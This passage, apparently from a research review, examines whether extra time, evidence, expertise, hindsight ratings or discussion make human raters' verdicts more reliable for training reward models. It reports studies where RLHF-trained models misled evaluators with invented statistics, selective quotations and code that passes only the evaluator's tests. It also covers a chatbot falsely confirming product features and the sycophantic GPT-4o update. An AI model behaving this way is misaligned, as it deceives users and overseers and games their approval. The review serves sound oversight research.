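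If raters don't have a stable preference before they are asked, a developer can't protect one by avoiding dialogue. The wording of the question or the rater's mood may still shape her answer. This argument is weaker when one response is plainly better, because Ghafouri and colleagues think people probably do have stable preferences in those cases. A dialogue would do harm if it persuaded raters to approve an invented source.

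Ghafouri and colleagues also list signs that a preference is genuine, which are that it lasts, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does and fits with her related attitudes. A developer could bring participants back after a month and see whether they still cared about garbage. That would expose a temporary effect, but it would not rule out successful propaganda, whose effects also last.

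A developer could measure the influence of the suggestions themselves by assigning them at random. If people who heard about garbage then took garbage into account, and people who heard about noise took noise into account, the dialogue would be supplying criteria. It might still be useful, as a good teacher is when she points out what a student has overlooked. The developer could then tell each group what the other had heard and let everyone reconsider. If people keep a criterion once they know how they came by it, it is more plausibly their own, although someone has to design this procedure too.

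### Who writes the rules

Designers choose who takes part, what they read, how long they have and whose answers count, and any of these choices can affect the outcome. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. When they removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. Discarding erratic ratings is more than a technical choice here, because it makes the standard stricter.

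Klingefjord and colleagues' definition of a value has a similar effect. It excludes political slogans before anyone votes, which they say removes many apparent conflicts. But it also rules out, before any comparison starts, the view that the political commitment is the important thing.

The woman who wrote that abortion was murder received a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to do so would violate her own faith. The interviewer program replied that the card concerned only ChatGPT's interactions with her. She accepted it "only with fellow Christians", and the interview ended with the card's wording unchanged. But the moral graph is meant to be a shared standard, so the program's reassurance was misleading about what her answer was for.

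The fourth view's best reply is that we know about this exchange because Klingefjord and colleagues published the transcript. A real procedure, like quick ratings, can leave a record where outsiders can find such faults. Developers can also run several designs and compare the results. If different interviewers, stories and time limits lead to the same verdict, it matters less who chose them.

The people affected could also help write the rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that developers can justify to each of these people on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. But the group would need rules for writing the rules, and someone would have to choose those too. Constitutions have the same problem, and countries manage it by adopting an initial text and allowing amendments. A procedure can work this way and be corrected over time, but this doesn't prove that its starting point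 was fair.

A fair procedure can also go wrong. Five conscientious raters might spend an hour on a reply and still miss an invented source. If their verdict were correct by definition, nobody could say they had made a mistake, and training would reward invented sources as before. Defenders can avoid this by having fact-checkers settle factual questions first, and by reopening any verdict that turns out to rest on a false belief. Their standard for facts then matches the second view's.

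An appeal is harder to handle when the facts are not in dispute. Suppose a second panel reads the same two replies to the young poet, follows the same rules and reverses the first panel's verdict. Experiments on group deliberation can show how often this happens. The rules could favor the later verdict or the larger panel's, or record a tie. Any of these would settle the case, but someone who thinks the first panel judged the poem better needs a standard that the rules do not supply.

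## Does more time change raters' verdicts for the better?

Researchers can measure how extra time affects raters' accuracy when a question has a known answer. Nobody has established which of the two replies to the young poet is better, so there they could measure only whether verdicts change. The best evidence about time therefore comes from reading comprehension and programming, where the right answers are known.

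### Forty-five seconds or an hour

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average nearly 4,000 words. They invited 45 online workers who had passed a reading test to answer questions under each of two conditions.

In the timed condition, workers read the question and its four options with no time limit. They then saw the text for 40 seconds, long enough to skim it or search for a keyword, and had five more seconds to answer. They chose correctly 48.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In the untimed condition, workers read the whole text before answering, and individual workers agreed with the final answer key 91.2 per cent of the time.

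That second figure is slightly inflated, because the answer key was the majority vote of the untimed workers themselves and the question's writer. So the researchers also gave 367 of the questions to new readers, three per question, whose majority vote matched the key on 93.5 per cent.

Five workers answered each question under a time limit, and a question counts as "hard" if most of them got it wrong. Just under half of the questions (3,360) were hard. The new readers, who had no time limit, got 89.1 per cent of the hard questions right, compared with 97.0 per cent of the rest.

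The gap is this large partly because of the study's design. Writers earned a bonus for each question that untimed workers could answer and most timed workers couldn't, and Pang and colleagues dropped questions that untimed workers found ambiguous. The result shows that time can matter a great deal, but not how often it matters in ordinary rating. The researchers also added easy questions of their own, such as who spoke a particular line, and workers answered 83.8 per cent of these correctly in the same 45 seconds. Practice made up for some of the missing time, as accuracy on the main timed questions rose from 39.5 per cent in the first round to 58.4 per cent in the last. In a 2018 attempt to predict slow judgments, people's quick and slow verdicts differed little.

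The untimed workers took 50 to 60 minutes to read a text and answer its 20 questions, or at most three minutes per question. They did well because they could read the text carefully once and use that reading for all 20 answers, whereas nobody can read 4,000 words in 40 seconds. A developer may therefore be able to buy slow judgments fairly cheaply by having one rater judge many replies about the same document.

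### Three minutes with a persuasive answer

Raters checking an AI's work have the added difficulty that its output may include arguments for the wrong verdict. Wen and colleagues tested this on the QuALITY questions and on programming problems, using two language models with about seven billion parameters each, which was small even in 2024.

For the reading task, the researchers kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one for each question. The language model picked one and wrote an argument for it. The researchers then trained the model against either a general reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena votes, or a task-specific one, trained on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

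Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each reading answer and could see the story. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. No evaluator knew whether an output came from before or after the training. The researchers then compared these verdicts with gold labels. Untimed readers provided the labels for the reading answers, and full test suites, averaging 34 tests per problem, provided those for the programs.

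| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positives, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

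A false positive is a wrong output that an evaluator approves. Wen and colleagues counted these only on questions that the language model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. The model's correctness barely changed. In the first column, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

Reduced effort by the evaluators doesn't explain the result. They used their full three minutes on the stories both before and after the language model was trained. On programs, they spent slightly longer after the model's training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always have this effect. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for matching the gold labels, correctness improved and false positives rose much less.

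Some of the evaluators' mistakes look easy to fix with more time. In one case the trained model made up statistics about the economics of academic publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The evaluator could have discovered this by searching the passage for the figures. In other cases the model quoted the story accurately but selectively, and an evaluator may need to read the whole story to notice. One incorrect program passed all four tests that its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8 per cent of the full suite. With another hour, the evaluator might have written a fifth test that the program failed, or become more confident that the program worked.

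We cannot tell from the experiment how many of the mistakes more time would have fixed, because no group of evaluators had more time. The experiment compares quick verdicts with gold labels set by untimed readers, who, unlike the evaluators, had never seen an argument for the wrong option. Someone who read such an argument first and then spent an hour with the story might do as well as those readers, or might spend the hour finding passages that seemed to support the argument.

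### Unlimited time without the story

The task-specific reward model offers a partial test because, according to Wen and colleagues, it was trained on judgments people made without a time limit. False positives rose by about 24 points with either reward model. If hurried ratings were the whole problem, the rise should have been smaller with the task-specific one.

The judgments came from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judges never saw the story, but read arguments by language models that had it. Software marked each quotation that matched the text. The researchers report 6,476 judgments and more than a thousand hours of judging, an average of more than nine minutes each. That is about three times as long as the evaluators had in the later experiment.

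Having time but not the story was therefore not enough to prevent the effect. The judges' accuracy suggests that they were neither careless nor easily fooled. They picked the right option 88 per cent of the time after reading a debate between two language models, and 78 per cent after questioning a single model that might be arguing for the wrong side. People who saw only the question and the options were right 60 per cent of the time. Letting judges question the debaters after each round did not change their accuracy, which suggests that they had already got what they could from the verified quotations.

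The trouble more likely came from how the judgments were used afterwards. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument, but not the story or any way to check quotations. If a judge rejects an argument because the software has not verified its main quotation, a reward model that sees only the wording cannot learn that reason. At best it learns which kinds of wording judges tended to reject, and a language model can avoid those while still inventing quotations.

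Slow judgments used as ground truth can be correct, but a reward model can reproduce them on new outputs only if it has access to the kind of evidence that the raters used.

### A dispute about the training

The missing story is also central to a critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the experiment's code and found that both reward models scored arguments without the story. The language model received only the opening of each story, and when they had GPT-4o check these openings, it judged 86 to 88 per cent insufficient to answer the questions. Training could therefore reward arguments for sounding right but could hardly make answers more accurate. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

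Chandna and colleagues next gave the full story to both the general reward model and the language model. They switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training; it had originally stayed near 50. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from having the full text.

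In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with one version of the critique, the original researchers say they withheld the story from the reward model deliberately, to imitate people who have too little time to check a long source. But a reward model with no story resembles a rater who has no time to read it at all. Workers in the 45-second condition saw the text for only 40 seconds, yet they did much better than guessing and answered most of the easy questions correctly. Hurried people catch some errors, so the set-up probably exaggerates the effect of training against hurried ratings.

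The critique leaves much of the original study unrefuted. Chandna and colleagues covered only one of the three experiments in full and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. A language model that is right 72 per cent of the time could still be more convincing in the other 28 per cent. In the programming experiment, they found that the study's code cut short about a third of the problems and limited the length of the programs. This may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

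People with three minutes and the full text of the story often approve persuasive wrong answers, and this finding doesn't depend on how realistic the training was. Realism does matter for the claim that ordinary training produces such answers, and the evidence for that claim is now much weaker for reading than for programming.

### What a rater's speed reveals

In all these experiments, the researchers decided how long people had. When raters set their own pace, the time they take can indicate how strong their preference is, because people usually choose faster when they strongly prefer one option. A developer could easily record response times.

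Psychologists often describe such choices with a drift-diffusion model. A rater's leaning starts at zero and wanders randomly, with a steady pull *v* towards reply A, or towards B if *v* is negative. She chooses A when the leaning reaches a boundary at *a*, and B when it reaches −*a*. A higher boundary means that she is more cautious. With the amount of randomness set to 1,

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}} \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

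The first formula is the Bradley–Terry formula from reward modelling, with a gap of 2*av* between the two scores. The second is new information. Some values show how they behave:

| Pull towards A (*v*) | Caution (*a*) | Chooses A | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
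| −0.5 | 1 | 27% | 0.92 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 12% | 3.05 |

When the pull rises from 2 to 3, the choices hardly change, and it would take hundreds of choices to distinguish the two levels. But the average response time falls by almost a third. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) presents a method for training reward models on both choices and response times. In its experiments on preferences between images, the method did significantly better than methods that used only choices. *ResponseRank* (2025) and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) belong to the same line of research.

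Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, want a reward model that can adapt to a new rater from a few of her choices, without retraining. They make the stronger claim that this is impossible from choices alone, even with unlimited data, but possible with response times added. Their proof, however, covers only a very simple network that applies one fixed linear rule to a summary of the choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters with different preferences make different choices in the long run if the pairs are varied enough, so a more flexible network could in principle work out a rater's preferences from enough choices. Response times may still reduce how many choices it needs.

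Speed measures how strongly a rater leans, not whether she is right. After training, the evaluators in the misleading-answers experiment approved more of the wrong answers to reading questions with complete confidence. If they also approved them quickly, a reward model that treated speed as strength of preference would give those mistakes extra weight. With text replies, a rater may also be slow because the reply is long or because she was interrupted.

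The drift-diffusion model also helps explain when more time should improve a verdict. Suppose A is the better reply and the rater has a slight pull of 0.5 towards it. If she doubles her caution, she takes about three times as long and chooses A 88 per cent of the time instead of 73, because the random errors that cause slips have more time to cancel out. Now suppose B contains a persuasive falsehood that biases raters towards it, so that her pull is −0.5. Doubling her caution then reduces her correct choices from 27 per cent to 12. More time helps her only if she uses it to find something that changes the pull, such as a passage that contradicts B.

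Existing logs of ratings could be misleading about the effect of extra time. According to the model, raters take longest over close pairs, where they also disagree most, so slow verdicts could look less reliable than quick ones even if extra time improved every one of them.

### An experiment that would isolate time

To measure how extra time affects verdicts, a researcher would have to assign time limits at random. She could draw evaluators from one pool and give each of them limits of, say, 3, 10 and 60 minutes on different outputs. Each output would need verdicts from different people under each limit, because nobody can judge an output afresh after spending an hour on it.

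She could withhold the source document in half of the cases. If an hour helped only the raters who had the document, we would know that the benefit came from reading it. If it also helped the others, thinking would account for some of the benefit.

Raters should also be able to decline to answer, because those short of time may otherwise guess, and their guesses will be counted as real verdicts. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) let raters look briefly at outside sources, but told them to choose "I don't know" if they still could not decide. For all seven language models, raters agreed more about whether the answers were clear than about whether they were accurate. Raters can judge clarity just by reading the answer, so extra time would probably change their verdicts on accuracy more, and researchers should score the two separately.

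The most expensive part would be training a separate reward model on the ratings from each time limit, then a separate language model against each reward model. Testing the time limits on a fixed set of outputs isn't enough, because training tends to preserve whatever errors the raters have no time to find. Evaluators under every time limit would judge every language model's outputs, and the researcher would compare how often each model was actually right. Both the reward models and the language models would need the source documents, or the experiment would lead to the same dispute as the last one.

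Raters could judge enough outputs to detect a large effect in a practical amount of time. If an hour per output reduced false positives from 65 to 45 per cent, about 95 wrong outputs under each time limit would give the researcher an 80 per cent chance of detecting the reduction at the usual threshold for statistical significance. This assumes that verdicts are independent. The group given an hour per output would need less than 100 hours, while Wen and colleagues used 150 hours in total. Detecting a fall from 60 to 55 per cent would take about 1,500 outputs under each limit, and so about 1,500 hours for that group.

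## Do evidence, expertise and experience of the results change verdicts?

An extra hour helps a rater little if she has nothing to look up. A developer can instead give her evidence, replace her with an expert, or wait until she has seen the results of someone acting on the reply. Each of these can change a verdict, but they differ in how often the change corrects an error.

### Search results, with and without the AI's opinion

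*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of helping raters check facts. The researchers, then mostly at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's language model Gemini. High-quality raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. Ordinary raters recruited online judged the same sentences and could search the web themselves. All the raters were deciding whether a sentence was true, so a changed verdict could only correct an error or introduce one.

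The researchers also built an AI fact-checker, which works as follows.

1. It splits the sentence into separate claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence about each claim.
3. It selects quotations from the pages it finds.
4. It explains whether the quotations support each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence.

The fact-checker does this 50 times per sentence. Its final verdict is the most common one, and its confidence is the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

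The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7 per cent of the sentences, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual raters and 80.6 per cent for their majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for the raters' majority vote. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

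They then recruited from the same pool of raters again and formed ten groups, averaging 72 people each, with people from the first experiment spread evenly among them. One group worked unaided and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. These are some of the results for individual raters on the 280 hard sentences:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
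|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than unaided |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than unaided |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on them too much. Their accuracy rose most when the AI was right and fell most when it was wrong, so it did not improve significantly overall. Only search results with selected quotations raised overall accuracy significantly, from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. The size of that gain is uncertain, because the two unaided figures in the table can't average 69.3 if the AI was right about 60 per cent of the time. Search results without quotations made no clear difference, perhaps because raters could already search for themselves.

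The quotations no longer helped significantly in a later round, when the unaided accuracy of individual raters on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate than when they worked alone. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice, but the raters also judged about 13 sentences an hour, down from 25 in the first round, so they may simply have been taking more care.

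In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before these results, Bridgers (2024) warned that an assistant can raise raters' average accuracy while making them less accurate wherever the assistant is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found this pattern on a larger scale in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, which included factual questions, possible lies by AI systems and plans an AI agent might carry out.

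In one condition, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models, in random order and with a short argument for each. The majority verdict of three raters was right 61.7 per cent of the time with this help and 62.5 per cent without it. The help lowered raters' accuracy from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, but raised it on those Sonnet got right. When Gemini instead split the task into parts and filled in most of the answers, overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent, but raters again caught fewer of the model's errors.

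Offering alternatives did not prevent this. On one set of questions about lying, some raters chose from Sonnet's list of answers without seeing which was its top answer. When the top answer was wrong and another on the list was right, these raters picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time.

The worst result was on FACTS, a set of factual questions, where Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The assistant could not search the web, so it gave raters plausible answers without new evidence. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons between conditions are observational, so differences between the groups of raters might explain some of the gap. Still, both studies suggest that developers should give raters sources they can check and leave out the AI's opinion.

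If AI assistance leads raters to repeat a model's mistakes, a reward model that makes the same mistakes will be scored as correct when it agrees with those raters.

### Confident mistakes

A source helps a rater only if she can tell what it implies, which may take expertise. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) was an early demonstration of how easily ordinary raters miss errors. One group of online workers marked specific errors in 900 texts, mostly written by language models, and another group scored the same texts for overall quality. A refusal to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, even though the first group had noticed them.

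Hosking and colleagues then used hidden instructions to make language models write either assertively or cautiously. They carefully labelled 300 examples for each type of error and compared their labels with the workers'. The workers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive texts. The workers also thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than normal ones, while the researchers found fewer. Scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, so a reward model trained on such quality scores could easily learn to favour a confident tone.

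The "experts" here were the researchers, who knew what they were testing, and the language models are now very old. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study, points to the same conclusion. Over three rounds of rating chatbot answers, evaluators often confused separate criteria such as correctness and relevance, and relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. Both the tasks and the rating forms changed between rounds, so it is hard to say which caused the shift.

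When an expert catches a factual error that an ordinary rater missed, she is probably pursuing the same aim more accurately. But experts can also want something different from ordinary raters. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), online workers judged the accuracy of short answers, which were scored on the Elo scale from chess. Correct answers scored 963 and answers with several major factual errors scored 955, which means workers would be expected to prefer the correct answer only 51 per cent of the time. Experts were much better at finding the errors, but when judging helpfulness they preferred longer answers more strongly than the workers did. They may have noticed useful detail that the workers overlooked, or they may just enjoy detail more than most users.

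### The same aim or a different one

Some recent comparisons find large gaps between experts and lay people, and others find none. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which concerns emotional support from chatbots, two clinically trained raters agreed well about how much replies soothed the user (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement) and fairly well about how much they helped the user see the situation differently (0.69). Lay raters agreed only weakly (0.08 to 0.27) on a similar but not identical measure.

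High agreement makes the experts' verdicts easier to use as a standard, but it doesn't show that they are right, because experts with the same training may share its assumptions. Low agreement among lay raters may mean that they were careless or that they find different things comforting.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examined advice for people whose abusers use technology against them, for example by tracking a phone. Experts labelled 22 responses "perfect", but lay participants' ratings of these did not differ significantly from their ratings of the others. With so few perfect responses, the study could have missed a modest difference. The participants also answered different questions from the experts, such as how hard the advice was to follow. They may have judged that correctly without being able to tell whether the advice was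 safe.

An expert could correct a lay rater's error. Suppose a reply tells an abused woman to delete a tracking app immediately. A lay rater approves because the instruction is clear, but an expert knows that deleting the app could alert the abuser and destroy evidence. The lay rater also wanted the woman to be safe, so would probably change the verdict after hearing this.

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and ordinary users both rated answers by language models above answers by licensed therapists on every quality they judged, including clarity, encouragement and respect. Readers can judge these qualities from the text alone. The therapists' expertise might matter more for judging whether the advice would work.

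A developer could separate accuracy from aims by asking experts and lay people to score each quality and then say how much it matters. Suppose a lay rater gives two replies these scores out of 10, and an expert disagrees with one of them:

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, according to the lay rater | 9 | 9 |
| Accuracy, according to the expert | 6 | 9 |
| Warmth, according to both | 9 | 5 |

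If accuracy and warmth count equally, the lay rater prefers A by 18 to 14. Correcting her mistake about A's accuracy narrows the lead to 15 to 14. If the expert, who sees that mistake, counts accuracy double, B wins by 23 to 21. The verdict changes only because the expert also cares more about accuracy, so a developer who replaced the lay rater's verdict with the expert's would adopt the expert's aims as well as her knowledge.

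People who think reward models should be judged by what raters want now would accept the corrected score but keep the weight the lay rater gives to each quality. After talking to the expert, the lay rater might also decide that she had cared too little about accuracy. She would then be changing her values, but at least she would have made that change herself.

### Feedback after the purchase

People discover some errors in a reply only when they act on it. A shopping assistant can please a customer by falsely telling her that a television has the resolution she wants, and she will find out when she gets it home. If developers collect her rating before then, they reward the assistant for the false claim.

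Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the rating afterwards. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Because waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, a language model simulates them. In the shopping version, training works like this:

1. A simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products whose features she cannot see.
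2. She decides which product to buy, if any.
3. A "world model", meaning a model that predicts what happens next, simulates the result. For example, she learns whether the television has the resolution she needs.
4. With this knowledge, she compares two such interactions and chooses the better one.
5. The researchers train the chatbot on her choices.

The mathematical argument compares two ways to estimate how well a reply serves the customer. In simplified form,

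$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s) \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P_W(s)\,U(s)$$

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, such as the television having or lacking the feature, and *U*(*s*) is how well things turn out for the customer in that state, given what she does. The customer assigns the state probability *b*(*s*) after reading the reply, and the world model assigns it probability *P*<sub>W</sub>(*s*). A misleading reply can change *b*, but it can't change *P*<sub>W</sub> if the reply is never part of the world model's input.

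Suppose the world model assigns a 20 per cent chance that the television has the feature. A good purchase is worth 1, a bad one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot falsely says the feature is confirmed, the customer becomes 95 per cent sure and buys. If it says the listing doesn't specify, she buys nothing.

| Reply | Value by foresight | Value by hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| "It has the feature" | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60 |
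| "The listing doesn't say" | 0 | 0 |

Foresight favours the false claim and hindsight favours the honest one.

After training chatbots both ways, Liang and colleagues tested them on 200 people, half with each chatbot. Participants had to find a product that met a given requirement. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product. The researchers also scored each decision. Not buying scored 0, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

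| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were nearly identical, even though one chatbot led people to much worse decisions. A developer who used those ratings as ground truth would have had almost no reason to prefer the better chatbot. Approval was also a poor guide to whether the system had done its job in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

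The study covers only error correction, since participants received a requirement and could not revise it. The results were also unusually easy to simulate, because a product either had the required feature or lacked it. People tested the finished chatbots, but the training feedback came from another language model, Llama 3.1, playing the customer. Real customers might have given different feedback.

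Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate world model is not a serious problem, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for misleading the customer about them. This argument holds for persuasion, but if the world model wrongly predicts that a certain brand of kettle will last for years, training will still teach the chatbot to recommend that brand.

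A simulated result is also closer to evidence than to experience. A rater can learn from it that the television lacks a feature, but she can't experience a week beside a lake by reading a description. Someone who takes that holiday might find that it suits the aims he already had, or might come to want rest more than sightseeing, so real experience can change values in ways that a short simulation probably can't.

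### Asking again two days later

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, propose collecting ratings from people who have had time to use a chatbot's advice. Their browser extension, BITE, asks users to rate a conversation about a topic such as travel or shopping. If a related email, such as a booking confirmation, later appears in Gmail, BITE shows the conversation again and asks for a second rating. Users can also choose to share which websites they visited between the two ratings.

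Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which were rated twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed 40 times and fell in 32 of those cases, while accuracy ratings changed 23 times and fell in 20. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (*p* = .045), and it would not have been after adjusting for the five qualities tested. Because the 71 pairs came from only eight people, a few people could also have had a large influence on the results.

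Interviews with the participants explain some of the changes. One woman lowered her rating after learning that ChatGPT had made an error. She had confidently passed on its description of a workplace policy to colleagues, and one of them told her that the policy had been repealed. Another participant said that the repeated questions made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her, and she decided to take its praise less seriously. She may have learned that the praise was unreliable, or started to care more about criticism.

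So far, Gebreegziabher and colleagues have tested only whether the method can collect such ratings, and have not trained a model on them. No comparison group gave a second rating without a related event, so we can't tell how much of the change came from events and how much from being asked twice. BITE also can't establish that a person acted on the advice, because it only detects an email with similar words.

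### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company was concerned about mental health, emotional dependence and risky behaviour.

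The update made several changes, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably increased flattery further because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. This was an early assessment, and the company published no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

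The results of OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good before the release, though none of the tests specifically measured flattery. A small number of users compared the new version with the old one and seemed to like it. However, some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI chose to follow the users' ratings rather than delay the release because of the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

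OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from early use and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

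By OpenAI's standards, the testers' impressions were more reliable than the users' ratings. But OpenAI does not report asking the users who had approved of the flattering replies whether they still did. Some would presumably have been embarrassed by their first reaction, and others might have wanted the flattery back. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged flattery, so the company could withdraw the update without knowing what these users would say. The case is good evidence that immediate approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about whether the users themselves had made a mistake.

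### Hindsight and luck

Hindsight bias can distort later verdicts. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A traveller whose hotel floods may blame the chatbot for not warning her, even if nobody could have predicted the flood. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this bias from better judgment or changed expectations.

Luck can mislead even a rater without this bias. Suppose a traveller faces a 2 per cent chance of losing £5,000, and insurance against the loss costs £40. Reply A recommends buying it and reply B recommends going without. Following A costs her £40, while following B costs her £100 on average. But in 98 trips out of 100 nothing goes wrong, and a traveller who judges only by the result will think A wasted her money.

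Collecting more of these verdicts doesn't help, because they don't record how much was at stake, as in Christiano's bridge example. If 98 per cent of travellers prefer B, a reward model that matches their preferences will score B about 3.9 points higher.

Simulation allows a better method, because a developer can run the same situation many times before anyone judges it. A rater could see that over 100 trips, A costs £4,000 in premiums while B leads to about two losses totalling £10,000. She would then judge the advice by its likely results instead of by one traveller's luck. Liang and colleagues define hindsight value as this kind of average, but they train on choices between pairs, which can fail to record how bad a rare disaster is. That hardly matters in their simulated shop, where the worst purchase loses no more than the best one gains.

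Seeing many results should also weaken hindsight bias, since it is harder to believe that a flood was bound to happen after reading about 98 trips without one. None of these studies tested this. A researcher could show all raters the same reply but give each rater one simulated result, chosen at random. Any difference in verdicts between raters who saw different results would measure how much a single result affects them. The researcher could then check whether the difference shrinks when raters see many results.

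An average is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. If the world model estimates that losses occur on 0.2 per cent of trips, B's average cost falls to £10 and the wrong reply ranks higher.

Averaging also fails when the results change what a person wants. Suppose someone asks whether to leave the city for a village. In some simulated futures she comes to love the quiet, and in others she becomes more attached to city life than before. Each future self rates the advice by the standards she holds then, so the average combines how well the move went with what she came to value. Running more simulations won't settle whether to use those standards or the ones she holds today. Carroll and colleagues posed the same choice with Bob.

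## Does discussion among raters improve their judgments?

Discussion lets each rater use what the others have noticed, although it doesn't add outside knowledge as a search engine or an expert would. If only one of five raters has spotted an invented source, the others would outvote her, but in a discussion she can show them the problem. They can also talk her out of a correct answer. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly on factual tasks with known answers.

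### A protocol, step by step

A deliberation protocol is a set of fixed rules for how raters exchange reasons and revise their ratings. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested one on workers from an online job platform. Applied to a pair of chatbot replies, it would work roughly like this:

1. **Independent rating.** Each rater reads both replies alone, picks one and states her confidence. Nobody can simply copy the first person to speak, and the developer can later see who changed her mind.
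2. **Written reason.** She highlights the passages behind her choice and explains it. Writing a reason can expose a mistake to the person making it, and it gives the others something to answer besides a bare vote.
3. **Exchange.** Software forms groups of three with one dissenter each, so that no group hears only one side. They discuss the pair in writing under pseudonyms, which makes tone of voice and status matter less.
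4. **Private second rating.** Each rater chooses again without seeing the others' new choices, so she has less reason to switch just to please them.
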